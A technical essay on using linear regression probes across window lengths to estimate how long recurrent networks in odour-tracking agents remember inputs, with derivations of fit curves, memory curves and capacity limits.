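# Linear Probing of Recurrent Hidden States Across Window Lengths: What the Fit Shows About an Agent's Memory

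## Recurrent memory, linear regression and the window-length procedure

The window-length procedure estimates how far back the memory of an artificial agent or an animal reaches. An experimenter summarises the agent's recent inputs as a single number, such as the average odour over the last n time steps, and uses linear regression to measure how closely activity in the agent's neural network follows that number. The experimenter repeats the fit for many values of n and takes the best-fitting n as the length of the agent's memory. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, used the procedure on simulated agents that search for the source of an odour in shifting wind.

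### Partial observation and the recurrent network

Memory helps an agent only when its current observation leaves out something it needs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, call such tasks partially observable. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) illustrates this with the T-maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows whether the reward at the far end is up or down. The cue is no longer visible when the agent has to turn, so an agent that acts only on its current observation must guess.

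This happens in practice. In *CORA*, Penzkofer, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without memory on a similar task, in which it must find a goal object, move along a corridor and choose between that object and a distractor. Its reward stayed at 0.5 because it chose between the two objects at random. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that can see its destination for five steps and then loses sight of it for forty. Their agent without memory levelled off at about 10% success with three other aircraft in the air. The agent with memory exceeded 75% at every stage of training, with up to ten aircraft.

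One remedy is to give the agent its last m observations at every step. This works when m is small, but as Eberhard and colleagues point out, the difficulty of learning a general function of the window grows exponentially with m. With four possible observations, a window of ten steps has about a million possible values.

A recurrent network compresses the past instead. It keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next, and updates it with each new input. In the simplest version, the one in the odour agents, the rule is

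h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the hidden state, with one entry for each unit of the network. The matrix W_h mixes the old hidden state into the new one, W_x brings in the current input, and b is a constant offset. The function tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. Training determines the values of W_h, W_x and b, and further layers turn h_t into an action. More elaborate networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) that Conrad and colleagues used, add learned gates that control how much old content the network keeps at each step.

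An input from k steps ago can affect h_t only through the hidden states in between. It has passed through W_h and tanh k times, and each pass may have shrunk it, amplified it or mixed it with other inputs. The entries of h_t have no time stamps or labels, so inspecting them individually rarely shows what they represent.

In theory, a recurrent agent's hidden state should ideally contain the belief vector, which Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) define in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* as the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that has the belief vector needs nothing else from its history to act optimally. According to *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), the hidden state is standardly interpreted as an approximation of this belief. But the belief vector is usually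 impossible to compute in a realistic task, and it need not resemble an average. The average odour over the last n steps is a history variable, a quantity computed from past inputs, and the experimenter is guessing that it might be useful for the network to keep.

### Linear regression in two directions

Linear regression predicts a quantity y as a weighted sum of other quantities plus a constant. It picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variance of y that the prediction accounts for:

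R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean)

An R² of 1 means the regression predicts every value exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the mean. R² can be negative on data not used in the fit.

An encoding fit uses v_t, the history variable at step t, to predict the activity of each hidden unit separately. A decoding fit, or linear probe, predicts v_t from all the hidden units together. The direction of the fit matters a great deal with many units, but it makes no difference with a single unit and a single variable, because R² is the square of their correlation either way.

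For example, a network might have two units that carry two unrelated signals, v and z, each with variance 1. Unit A's activity is v + z, and unit B's is z. A decoding fit recovers v perfectly by subtracting B from A, so its R² is 1. An encoding fit accounts for half the variance of A and none of the variance of B, so its R² is 0.25 when averaged over the two units, or one third when each unit is weighted by its variance. The decoding fit measures whether a weighted sum of the hidden state can recover v, while the encoding fit measures how much of the network's activity v accounts for. A network that holds v perfectly while also doing many other things will therefore have a high decoding R² and a low encoding R².

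On the data used for fitting, the R² of a decoding fit is never below the highest R² that an encoding fit reaches for any one unit, because the decoding fit can put all its weight on that unit. If two studies each report an R² of 0.6, the figures are therefore comparable only when one knows the direction of each fit and, for an encoding fit, how the experimenter combined the units into one figure. Singh and colleagues regressed neural activity onto the history variable, so by that description their procedure is an encoding fit.

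Most work on artificial networks goes in the decoding direction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to neuroscience, where researchers trained linear classifiers on brain scans to work out what a brain region represents. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these classifiers to thermometers, because they take a reading without altering the network. They used each probe to answer the question "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" Their probes predicted categories, but the same idea applies to a probe for average odour, which predicts a number.

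*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining neural networks, ranks probes among the most widely used. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several probe designs on Google's Gemini models, with the linear probe as a baseline. For agents with recurrent memory, experimenters often use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so that the fit does not rely on accidental patterns in the data. Conrad and colleagues fit ridge probes to their drone's hidden state and report 1 minus the mean squared error on targets rescaled to variance 1, which is effectively R².

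### Plain and exponential averages

The history variable needs an exact definition because "average over the last n steps" can mean two things. One is a plain moving average, which adds up the last n inputs and divides by n, so it weights those inputs equally and excludes older ones.

An exponential average has no such edge. It starts from its own previous value and moves part of the way towards the new input:

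y_t = (1 − α) y_{t-1} + α x_t

The newest input has weight α, and each older input has 1 − α times the weight of the next newer one, so the weights are α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on. Such averages are a natural first guess for a recurrent network because a single unit that feeds back to itself with a weight between 0 and 1, with the tanh left out, computes an exponential average of its input up to a constant factor, which makes no difference to the regression.

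An exponential average has no finite window, so it must be assigned a length before it can be plotted on the same axis as plain averages. The Python data library pandas, whose documentation Singh and colleagues cite for their window sizes, offers several parameters for this, including the span. *Windowing operations*, in the pandas documentation, defines an average of span s as having α = 2/(s + 1), so each step keeps a fraction (s − 1)/(s + 1) of the previous average.

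The formula is meant to make spans comparable to window lengths. In a plain average over n steps, the inputs are on average (n − 1)/2 steps old. In an exponential average of span s, the weighted average age of the inputs is (s − 1)/2. A span of 10 and a plain window of 10 therefore have the same average input age, but the exponential average puts more weight on the newest inputs and also gives small weights to inputs more than 10 steps old.

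A third convention, common in physics and neuroscience, is the time constant, the number of steps after which an input's influence has fallen to about 37% (1/e) of its starting value. If a fraction d of the influence survives each step, the time constant is −1/ln d. For a span s, d = (s − 1)/(s + 1), so the time constant is very close to s/2 for all but the shortest spans. Singh and colleagues also apply the −1/ln d conversion to decay rates inside the network.

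| Span s | Weight of newest input | Fraction surviving each step | Time constant (steps) | Share of weight on the last s inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 5.0 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 25.0 | 86% |

A span of 50 and a time constant of 25 steps describe the same average, so a reader who compares one study's span directly with another's time constant can mistake the factor of two for a difference in memory.

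A small example shows how the two kinds of average behave. Let the odour over five steps be 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and take a span of 3, so that α is 0.5. Starting from zero, each new value is halfway between the old value and the new input:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exponential average, span 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5625 |
| Plain average, 3 steps | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

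The plain average, with zeros assumed before the first step, stays at one third from step 2 onwards, even at step 5, when the second whiff enters the window as the first drops out. Its value is the same whether a whiff has just arrived or is about to leave. The exponential average halves with every empty step and jumps when odour returns. At step 5 it is 0.5625, with 0.5 from the second whiff and 0.0625 left from the first.

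Old observations leave a trace in an exponential average, and how useful that trace is depends on how precisely it can be read. Eberhard and colleagues, who study exponential averages as a form of memory, prove that under mild conditions two different finite histories never produce the same average, so in principle the whole past can be recovered from it. They also prove that histories which agree on their last m observations give averages that differ very little. At a span of 10, if two histories are identical over the last 20 steps, their averages differ by less than 2% of the largest possible difference. The window length of an exponential average therefore sets how quickly old observations fade, but no observation is cut off completely.

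By default, pandas rescales the early values to make up for the missing past, which turns the sequence above into 0, 0.67, 0.29, 0.13, 0.58. The recursive version in the table requires `adjust=False`. The difference between the two versions shrinks as an episode goes on, but at a span of 50 it takes about a hundred steps to fall to 2%, which is a large part of a short episode.

### The procedure step by step

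With these definitions the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the trained agent through many episodes under varied conditions, with its weights frozen, and record the input and the hidden state at every step.
2. Choose a range of window lengths, for instance every span from 1 to 100, and compute the history variable for each. Restart the average at the beginning of every episode, so that odour from one episode does not leak into the next.
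3. Divide the episodes into a set for fitting and a set for scoring.
4. For each window length, fit the regression on the first set, in the encoding or the decoding direction, using the same time steps throughout.
5. Compute R² on the held-out episodes.
6. Plot R² against window length. This is the fit curve, and its peak marks the best-fitting window.

Most of the possible mistakes are in the third step. Successive hidden states within an episode are nearly identical, and so are successive values of a slow average. If the experimenter randomly assigns individual time steps to the fitting and scoring sets, the scoring set will contain many near-duplicates of the fitting set, and R² will be too high. Splitting by episode avoids this. Conrad and colleagues fitted their probes on runs from 250 random seeds and scored them on 250 others. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), which reads hidden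 task variables out of an agent's recurrent memory, fits on 64 tasks and scores on 256. Splitting by episode matters more for decoding fits, which tune one weight per hidden unit, than for encoding fits, which treat each unit separately and tune only a slope and a constant.

At a span of 1, the left end of the curve, the exponential average is the current input, so R² measures how strongly the hidden state reflects that input. A curve that peaks at span 1 and falls from there gives no evidence that the hidden state averages over past inputs.

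### Three claims a peak may be taken to support

Suppose the fit curve peaks at a span of 10, with an R² of 0.9 on held-out episodes. To say that the agent remembers the last ten steps of odour is to make three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that someone who could see only the hidden state could work out the recent average odour from it. A high held-out R² supports this quite directly, but it does not show that training put the information there. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

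A stronger claim is that the network holds the information at that timescale, so that 10 steps is a property of the agent's memory. This claim depends on the whole shape of the curve. Averages over 8, 10 and 12 steps are strongly correlated, so a network that stores any one of them will score well on all three. The peak also depends on how the odour fluctuates, because when the signal changes slowly, even the current input approximates the recent average fairly well.

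The strongest claim is that the agent uses the information, so that its actions would change if the stored average changed. No regression on recorded activity can establish this, however high its R². *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this point about probes in general, and *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which probes the state of AI agents just before they act, accordingly limits its claims to prediction. The average may be in the hidden state as a by-product of another computation, while the layers that compute the action do not use it. To test whether the agent uses the average, an experimenter has to alter the hidden state, or cut off the history that feeds it, and observe the agent's actions.

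## What the fit curve should look like when the memory is known

Before applying the window-length procedure to a trained network, we can calculate what it returns for a memory of known length. If a single unit keeps an exponential average with a span of 8, the procedure should return 8. Whether it returns the correct length depends on the kind of average used in the regression, how the input fluctuates and how many units there are. The curves below assume unlimited data, so they have no sampling error.

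### One unit and uncorrelated input

Suppose the inputs at different steps are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The hidden unit h_t and the history variable v_t are both weighted sums of past inputs:

h_t = b_0 x_t + b_1 x_{t-1} + b_2 x_{t-2} + …

v_t = a_0 x_t + a_1 x_{t-1} + a_2 x_{t-2} + …

Two terms contribute to the covariance only if they contain the same input, so the covariance is Σ a_k b_k, and the variances are Σ a_k² and Σ b_k². With one unit and one variable, R² is the squared correlation:

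R² = (Σ a_k b_k)² / (Σ a_k² · Σ b_k²)

R² therefore measures how well the two sets of weights overlap. Radio astronomers use the unsquared overlap to rate their search methods. *Optimal periodicity searching* (2020) uses it to measure how well a search template matches the true shape of a pulse from a pulsar, a star whose radio signal arrives in regular pulses.

If the unit keeps a fraction λ of its value at each step, its weights are (1 − λ)λ^k. If the exponential average in the regression keeps a fraction μ, its weights are (1 − μ)μ^k. Summing the geometric series gives

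R² = (1 − λ²)(1 − μ²) / (1 − λμ)²

With s0 for the unit's span and s for the span in the regression, this becomes

R² = 4·s·s0 / (s + s0)²

The fit leaves a fraction ((s − s0)/(s + s0))² of the variance unexplained, which is zero only when s = s0. The curve therefore peaks in the right place, at a height of 1.

The peak is also broad. A window twice as long as the memory still gives an R² of 0.89, one four times as long gives 0.64, and one ten times as long gives 0.33. Windows that are too short by the same factors give the same values. For a unit with a memory span of 10, every window span from 8.2 to 12.2 gives at least 0.99, and every one from 6.3 to 15.8 gives at least 0.95. R² falls to half its peak only when the window is 5.8 times too long or too short.

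The curve depends only on the ratio of s to s0, so on a logarithmic axis every memory produces the same symmetrical hump, shifted left or right. On a linear axis the hump rises steeply and has a long tail on the right. A long memory looks less precisely determined there than a short one, although the relative precision is the same.

Because the peak is broad, even a coarse search finds its height quite well. *Optimal periodicity searching* recommends trying template widths that double each time. If the candidate spans double in the same way, one is always within a factor of √2 of the true span, so the best fit on the grid reaches at least 0.97. However, the grid locates the peak only to within about 40%.

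### An error of one step

The formula assumes that h_t and v_t both include the current input, as they do under the odour agents' update rule. *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks* (Marzen, 2017) and *Memory and Information Processing in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Goudarzi, Marzen and colleagues, 2016) instead define the state at step n to contain inputs only up to step n − 1. If an experimenter pairs such a state with an average running up to step n, the average includes an input that the network has not yet received.

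This slip multiplies R² by μ². R² falls less for long windows than for short ones, because the extra input has little weight in them, so the peak moves to the right. For a unit with a span of 8 and uncorrelated input, the peak moves to 14 and its height falls from 1 to 0.70.

The extreme case is a unit that holds only the previous input. It does no averaging, yet its fit curve peaks at a span of 6. The peak's height, only 0.25, should make an experimenter suspicious, but its position alone would suggest an ordinary short memory.

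### A plain average moves the peak

Now suppose the regression uses a plain average of the last W inputs while the unit still keeps an exponential one. Each weight in the plain average is 1/W, so its squared weights add up to 1/W. The unit's squared weights add up to 1/s0, and the overlap is (1 − λ^W)/W. Putting these into the general formula gives

R² = s0·(1 − λ^W)² / W

For a unit with a span of 8, λ is 7/9, and the two kinds of regression give these curves:

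| Window length (s or W) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², exponential average | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| R², plain average | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The plain average fits best at 5 steps, with an R² of 0.82. No plain window fits perfectly, because the unit gives its newest input the most weight while a plain window weights all its inputs equally. A longer window captures more of the old inputs that the unit still holds, but it overweights them.

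Radar engineers met the same problem in the 1960s. The ideal filter for detecting a rectangular pulse in noise is a flat window as long as the pulse, and Craig (1968), in *RLC Realizations of Approximations to Matched Filters for a Rectangular Pulse*, looked for simple circuits to replace it. A circuit with a plain exponential response did best when the pulse lasted 1.2564 of its time constants, achieving 0.8145 of the ideal signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio is the squared overlap of the two shapes, so Craig's figures give an independent check on the formula. A unit with a span of 8 has a time constant of 3.98 steps, so the best window by Craig's result is 1.2564 times 3.98, or 5.0 steps. The height in the table is slightly above Craig's because the steps are discrete.

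The unit's memory has a span of 8, a best-fitting plain window of 5 steps, and a time constant of about 4 steps. All three numbers correctly describe the same memory. For longer memories, the best-fitting plain window settles at about 63% of the span.

The error can also go the other way. If a network kept a plain average of its last 10 inputs, a regression on exponential averages would peak at a span of 16, again with an R² of about 0.82. Someone who took the span as the number of steps remembered would overestimate the memory by 60%.

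### Slowly varying input flattens the curve

Odour readings at successive steps tend to resemble each other, so it is unrealistic to assume uncorrelated input. When the input changes slowly, its present value carries information about its past, so some of what the fit measures as the network's memory comes from the input itself. *Transient Information Flow in a Network of Excitatory and Inhibitory Model Neurons* calls this the "self-memory" of the input. In a simulated network of 200 neurons, it found that the persistence of information depended clearly on how slowly the input changed. Part of that persistence requires no memory, because guessing that a slowly changing input has stayed the same is usually right.

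To calculate the effect, suppose that inputs k steps apart have a correlation of ρ^k. The covariance between the unit and the average in the regression now includes every pair of inputs. A pair with ages i and j contributes in proportion to λ^i μ^j ρ^|i−j|. Goudarzi and colleagues give the corresponding double sum for linear networks of any size, and for two exponential averages it has a simple closed form. Correlation in the input multiplies R² by

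(1 − λμρ²)² / ((1 − λ²ρ²)(1 − μ²ρ²))

This factor is 1 when μ = λ and greater than 1 everywhere else (for ρ above 0). The peak therefore stays at the true span with a height of 1, while the rest of the curve rises towards it. For the unit with a span of 8:

| Span in the regression | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², ρ = 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
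| R², ρ = 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| R², ρ = 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

At ρ = 0.99, every span from 1 to 28 gives an R² of at least 0.95. A span of 1 is just the current input, which alone explains 97% of the variance of a unit that does average. A high R² at a span of 8 is therefore very weak evidence of memory unless the experimenter also reports how much lower R² is at a span of 1.

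Correlated input also makes the curve asymmetric. With uncorrelated input, spans of 1 and 64 fit equally badly. At ρ = 0.9, the short span gives 0.77 and the long one 0.49, so the curve is stronger evidence against windows that are much too long than against windows that are much too short.

The peak stays in the same place only because the regression uses the right kind of average. With a plain average, the best window for the same unit moves from 5 steps at ρ = 0 to 7 steps at ρ = 0.9, where R² is 0.98. Two experimenters who recorded the same network, one in a gusty plume and the other in a smooth one, could therefore report different memory lengths. Slow input also makes the one-step error described above hard to notice. At ρ = 0.9 that error moves the exponential peak from 8 to about 11, but R² at the peak is still 0.99.

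Measures based on recovering individual past inputs have the same weakness. Marzen derives a total memory score for a one-unit linear network. By that formula, a unit that holds only the latest input scores 1 when inputs are uncorrelated and about 5.5 when ρ is 0.905. In an odour task, the experimenter does not fully control ρ, because the agent's path through the plume determines how long each whiff lasts. The same network can therefore give curves of different widths depending on whether the agent stays inside the plume or loses it during an episode.

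### Two units with different spans

Trained networks have many units, which may forget at different rates. The simplest case has two units with spans of 4 and 40, both receiving the same uncorrelated input.

An encoding fit produces one curve for each unit, with peaks at 4 and 40. Averaging the two R² values at each window length gives the middle row of this table. The bottom row is a decoding fit from the same two units.

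| Span in the regression | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12.6 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding fit, mean R² of the units | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Decoding fit, R² | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The averaged encoding curve has a single peak at 12.6, the geometric mean of 4 and 40, though no unit in the network has a span near 12.6. The curve peaks there because 12.6 fits both units tolerably, whereas each true span fits one unit perfectly and the other badly.

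Each unit's curve is so broad that the two peaks merge into one unless the longer memory span is more than about 14 times the shorter (the exact ratio is (2 + √3)²). A single smooth peak is therefore poor evidence for a single timescale. Plotting the units separately would reveal the mixture in this example, but it would not help if each unit carried a blend of the two averages.

The figure of 12.6 depends on giving both units equal weight. Some experimenters weight each unit by its variance instead. An exponential average of uncorrelated input has variance 1/s0, so the fast unit has ten times the variance of the slow one. Weighted this way, the curve peaks at a span of 4.2, with an R² of 0.94.

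Dropping the factor 1 − λ, so that both units follow h_t = λh_{t−1} + x_t, gives the slow unit the larger variance and moves the peak to about 37. This changes only the scale of the units, and the network retains the same information about past inputs. The timescale from an encoding fit to a whole network is therefore weighted towards the units that count most in the score.

The decoding fit has no such dependence on scale, because the regression can multiply each unit by whatever weight it needs. For spans of 4 and 40, the share of variance it misses is

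1 − R² = ((s − 4)/(s + 4))² · ((s − 40)/(s + 40))²

This is zero at both true spans. But R² stays at or above 0.93 between them and above 0.9 for every span from 2 to 80. The regression can combine a fast and a slow average to approximate most of the averages with spans between those two, and some with spans outside them.

By Cauchy's determinant identity, each additional unit with its own span contributes another factor of the same form. Since each factor is less than 1, an extra unit always brings the curve closer to 1. A third unit with a span of 12.6 raises the lowest point between 4 and 40 to 0.997. Singh and colleagues gave their agents 64 units, and a noise-free linear network of that size, with well-spread spans, would produce a decoding curve so flat that its highest point would mean almost nothing.

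With decoding, the fit also drops less when the network keeps a different kind of average from the one being probed. Craig calculated how well more elaborate circuits can imitate a flat window. In network terms, a chain of two leaky units, each feeding the next, could yield a plain average with an R² of 0.886, and a chain of four could reach 0.930. Units that oscillate as they decay do better, reaching 0.914 with two units and 0.947 with three. The regression builds the flat window by combining the units' different responses, even though the units don't obviously contain one.

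A linear fit can also miss information that is present. The proof by Eberhard and colleagues that an exponential average can preserve a whole history requires observations coded as linearly independent vectors, and the values of a single odour reading are not linearly independent. But their argument still works for a unit with a decay of 7/9 whose input is always 0 or 1, because two different histories of the same length never leave it with the same value. A nonlinear readout could therefore, in principle, compute the plain five-step average exactly from that unit, although the linear R² is only 0.82. The readout would have to be very sensitive, because quite different recent inputs can leave the unit with almost the same value, and a little noise would make the exact computation impossible. The linear R² is a fair guide to what a simple downstream layer can use, but it does not measure all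 the information in the unit.

### When the unit also receives feedback

So far, each unit has forgotten at a fixed rate given by its update rule. In a trained network, we can rarely read the rate from the rule. Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, examine the leaky unit, which keeps a fraction 1 − α of its old value and adds α times a new value passed through tanh. Researchers commonly infer the unit's timescale from α alone. Ohno and Kumagai point out that the usual justification assumes that no input arrives after the moment of interest and that the new value does not depend on the old hidden state.

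They show that the restriction on later input is unnecessary if one tracks how much a small change in the state at one step alters the state at later steps, rather than tracking the state itself. Without feedback, this influence fades at the rate 1 − α whatever the inputs are. Dependence on the old state is a more serious problem. Suppose α is 0.5, so that the leak by itself implies a span of 3. If the unit also feeds back to itself with a weight of 0.8, then for small signals, where tanh is nearly a straight line, it keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 of its value at each step, and its actual span is 19. A fit curve would show this longer span, which someone reading only the leak from the weights would miss.

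With larger signals, tanh flattens out, the feedback weakens and the unit forgets faster. The unit then has no single memory span, because its decay varies between 0.9 and 0.5 depending on the strength of recent input. The peak of the fit curve is therefore a compromise across the recorded episodes.

Ohno and Kumagai also measured how strongly each past input affected the training loss in an LSTM on two classification tasks and in a leaky network on one of them. In all three cases, the influence faded exponentially with the input's age when training began, but no longer did after training. Exponential forgetting is therefore a reasonable first assumption for a new network but a doubtful one once it is trained. If the forgetting isn't exponential, even the best exponential average has somewhat the wrong shape, and the peak may be lower and displaced, as it was for the plain window.

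### Reading position, height and width

The position of the peak equals the unit's span only when the regression uses the right kind of average with the right timing and the activity contains a single timescale. Under those conditions, slow input doesn't shift the peak, though it makes the peak harder to locate with limited data. When the conditions fail, the position still shows which average fits best, and researchers can compare it between networks recorded with the same inputs and scored in the same way, but it is not the number of steps the network remembers.

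A network trained on a predictive task may have a short memory because a longer one would make its predictions worse, even if it is capable of a longer one. Marzen calculated which decay makes a one-unit linear network best at predicting its future input. When the input's correlation fades at a single exponential rate, the best decay is zero, since the latest input contains everything useful for the prediction. When the input mixes a fast and a slow component, the best decay in her example is about 0.8, which corresponds to a span of 9. A unit with a decay close to 1 is best at recalling past inputs, but it predicts nothing about the future of the single-rate input.

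The height of the curve depends on how much of the unit's variance comes from the average. If that share is c and the rest comes from activity unrelated to the odour, R² at every window length is c times what it would be if the unit kept only the average. This lowers the curve without moving the peak. A plain-average peak of 0.82 therefore has at least two explanations. The unit may keep only an exponential average, or it may keep a plain average that makes up 82% of its variance.

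Fitting both kinds of average can distinguish these cases. The exponential fit reaches 1 in the first case but only about 0.67 in the second. The comparison works best with fast-changing input, because at ρ = 0.9 even the wrong kind of average fits almost perfectly. It also assumes that the remaining activity is unrelated to the odour. In an agent that moves in response to what it smells, activity related to turning or speed will correlate with recent odour, which can shift the peak as well as change its height.

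Width is the most neglected of the three features, but it can show that the assumed memory model is wrong. With uncorrelated input, the R² for an exponential memory stays at or above half its peak over a 34-fold range of spans. For a unit that holds a single past input, such as the one in the alignment example, the range is only about 11-fold. A curve much narrower than the exponential prediction therefore suggests that the unit gives most weight to inputs of a particular age. A broader curve may result from slowly varying input or from a memory with several timescales.

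To tell these last two apart, the experimenter can run the agent's recorded odour sequence through a simulated unit with the best-fitting span and compute that unit's fit curve. The simulated curve includes any broadening the input causes, without assuming that the input's correlation follows ρ^k. If the network's own curve, rescaled to the same height, is still clearly broader, slow input cannot fully explain the width, and a mixture of timescales becomes the more likely explanation.

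## What networks of known design remember, delay by delay

A window average combines many past inputs into one number, so a good fit does not show which of those inputs the hidden state has kept. An older method, from reservoir computing, recovers past inputs one at a time. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (Wringe, Trefzer and Stepney, 2024) describes the usual design, the echo state network. The experimenter draws the recurrent network's W_h and W_x at random, keeps them fixed and fits only a linear readout from the hidden state to the desired output, often by ridge regression. The experimenter also discards the first part of each recording so that the results do not depend on the network's starting state. Since only the readout needs fitting, a physical object can serve as the network, and one early example was a bucket of water.

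### Memory curves and memory capacity

Herbert Jaeger introduced the method in a 2002 report, *Short term memory in echo state networks*. The experimenter feeds the network a long sequence of uncorrelated random inputs. For each delay k, a decoding fit then recovers the input of k steps ago from the current hidden state. With w for the readout weights, its R² is

M_k = 1 − min_w E[(x_{t−k} − w·h_t)²] / Var(x)

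The memory curve is M_k plotted against k, and the memory capacity is the sum of M_k over all delays, starting at k = 0. Some authors start the sum at k = 1, so published capacities may not be directly comparable.

For a single unit that keeps an exponential average with decay λ, M_k = (1 − λ²)λ^{2k}. The table compares such a unit with three other linear networks. In a delay line, each unit passes its value to the next, so ten units hold exactly the last ten inputs. In the ring, each unit passes on 0.9 times its value, and the last unit feeds back into the first.

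| Network | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, span 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Two units, spans 4 and 40 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Delay line, 10 units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ring, 10 units | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 10 |

### Why capacity cannot exceed the number of units

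In every row the capacity equals the number of units, which Jaeger proved is the maximum for uncorrelated input. The limit can be explained geometrically by treating the past inputs as perpendicular axes and the correlation between two signals as the cosine of the angle between them. The N hidden units then span a space of N dimensions, and M_k is the squared length of the k-th axis's projection onto that space. If the space lies entirely within the one spanned by the past inputs, the M_k sum to exactly N. Noise and nonlinear responses tilt the hidden units' space partly outside the inputs' space, and the sum falls below N.

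A linear network without noise nearly always reaches the bound. *Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2024) brings together the relevant proofs. An input enters the hidden state along the vector W_x, lies along W_h W_x one step later, along W_h² W_x after two steps, and so on. The capacity is the number of independent directions among these vectors. If the experimenter draws the weights from continuous distributions and scales W_h so that old inputs fade, there are N such directions with probability 1.

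Linear networks of the same size therefore differ only in how they distribute their capacity over the delays. Ballarin and colleagues also prove that the input weights W_x have no effect on the memory curve if the network reaches the bound. The curve then depends only on the eigenvalues of W_h, which set how fast the network's patterns of activity fade and whether they oscillate.

An untrained network can thus pass a decoding test. A random linear network of 64 units has a memory capacity of 64, which training could not raise. A regression on its hidden state would recover the most recent inputs and their averages almost perfectly. Training may still change how recall varies with delay, but an experimenter has to measure the same network before training to find out.

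Correlated inputs can push the capacity above the bound, as in Marzen's one-unit example, because the axes are no longer perpendicular and the projections partly count the same information twice. Goudarzi and colleagues calculated the capacity of ring networks whose input had exponentially fading correlations. The capacity rose steadily with correlation strength and exceeded the number of units. Capacity therefore does not measure how many readings of a smooth odour signal the network has stored.

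### Good averages with poor recall

A network can store a weighted sum of past inputs without storing the individual inputs. If one unit stores the plain average of the last ten inputs, and those inputs are uncorrelated, the fit at a window of 10 is perfect, but M_k is only 0.1 for each of them. The two-unit network in the table is a less obvious example. Its decoding fit stays above 0.9 over a wide range of spans, but the current input is the only one it recalls with an R² above 0.25.

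Conversely, a linear probe can recover each recent input well but fail to recover their average. Suppose nine units hold the nine differences between successive inputs among the last ten. A regression on these units recovers each of the ten inputs with an R² of 0.9, but its R² for their average is 0 because the average is uncorrelated with all nine differences.

In principle, an experimenter can get from averages to single inputs by comparing neighbouring windows. If v_n is the plain average over n steps, then

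x_{t−n+1} = n·v_n − (n − 1)·v_{n−1}

With perfect fits at windows of 9 and 10, the subtraction gives the input from nine steps ago exactly, but it magnifies small errors. If both fits have an R² of 0.99, they guarantee an R² of only 0.62 for that single input. At windows of 49 and 50, fits of the same quality guarantee nothing about the single input. A network can therefore have fit curves that look almost perfect and still recall individual inputs very poorly, especially old ones.

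The task determines which of the two curves matters. An agent that estimates the local odour concentration may need only the average, whereas one in a T-maze needs a particular past observation.

### Why published capacities disagree with the theorem

Many published simulations report capacities for linear networks that contradict the theorem. According to Ballarin and colleagues, the discrepancies are purely numerical.

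The finite length of the simulation is one source of error. A regression on N units always fits some accidental correlation, so with T recorded steps M_k comes out too high by about N/(T − k), even at delays where the network has kept nothing. The excess is small at any single delay, but it adds up when M_k is summed over delays to give the capacity. For 100 units and 500 delays, the formula implies a capacity about 5 too high with 10,000 steps and about 69 too high with 1,000.

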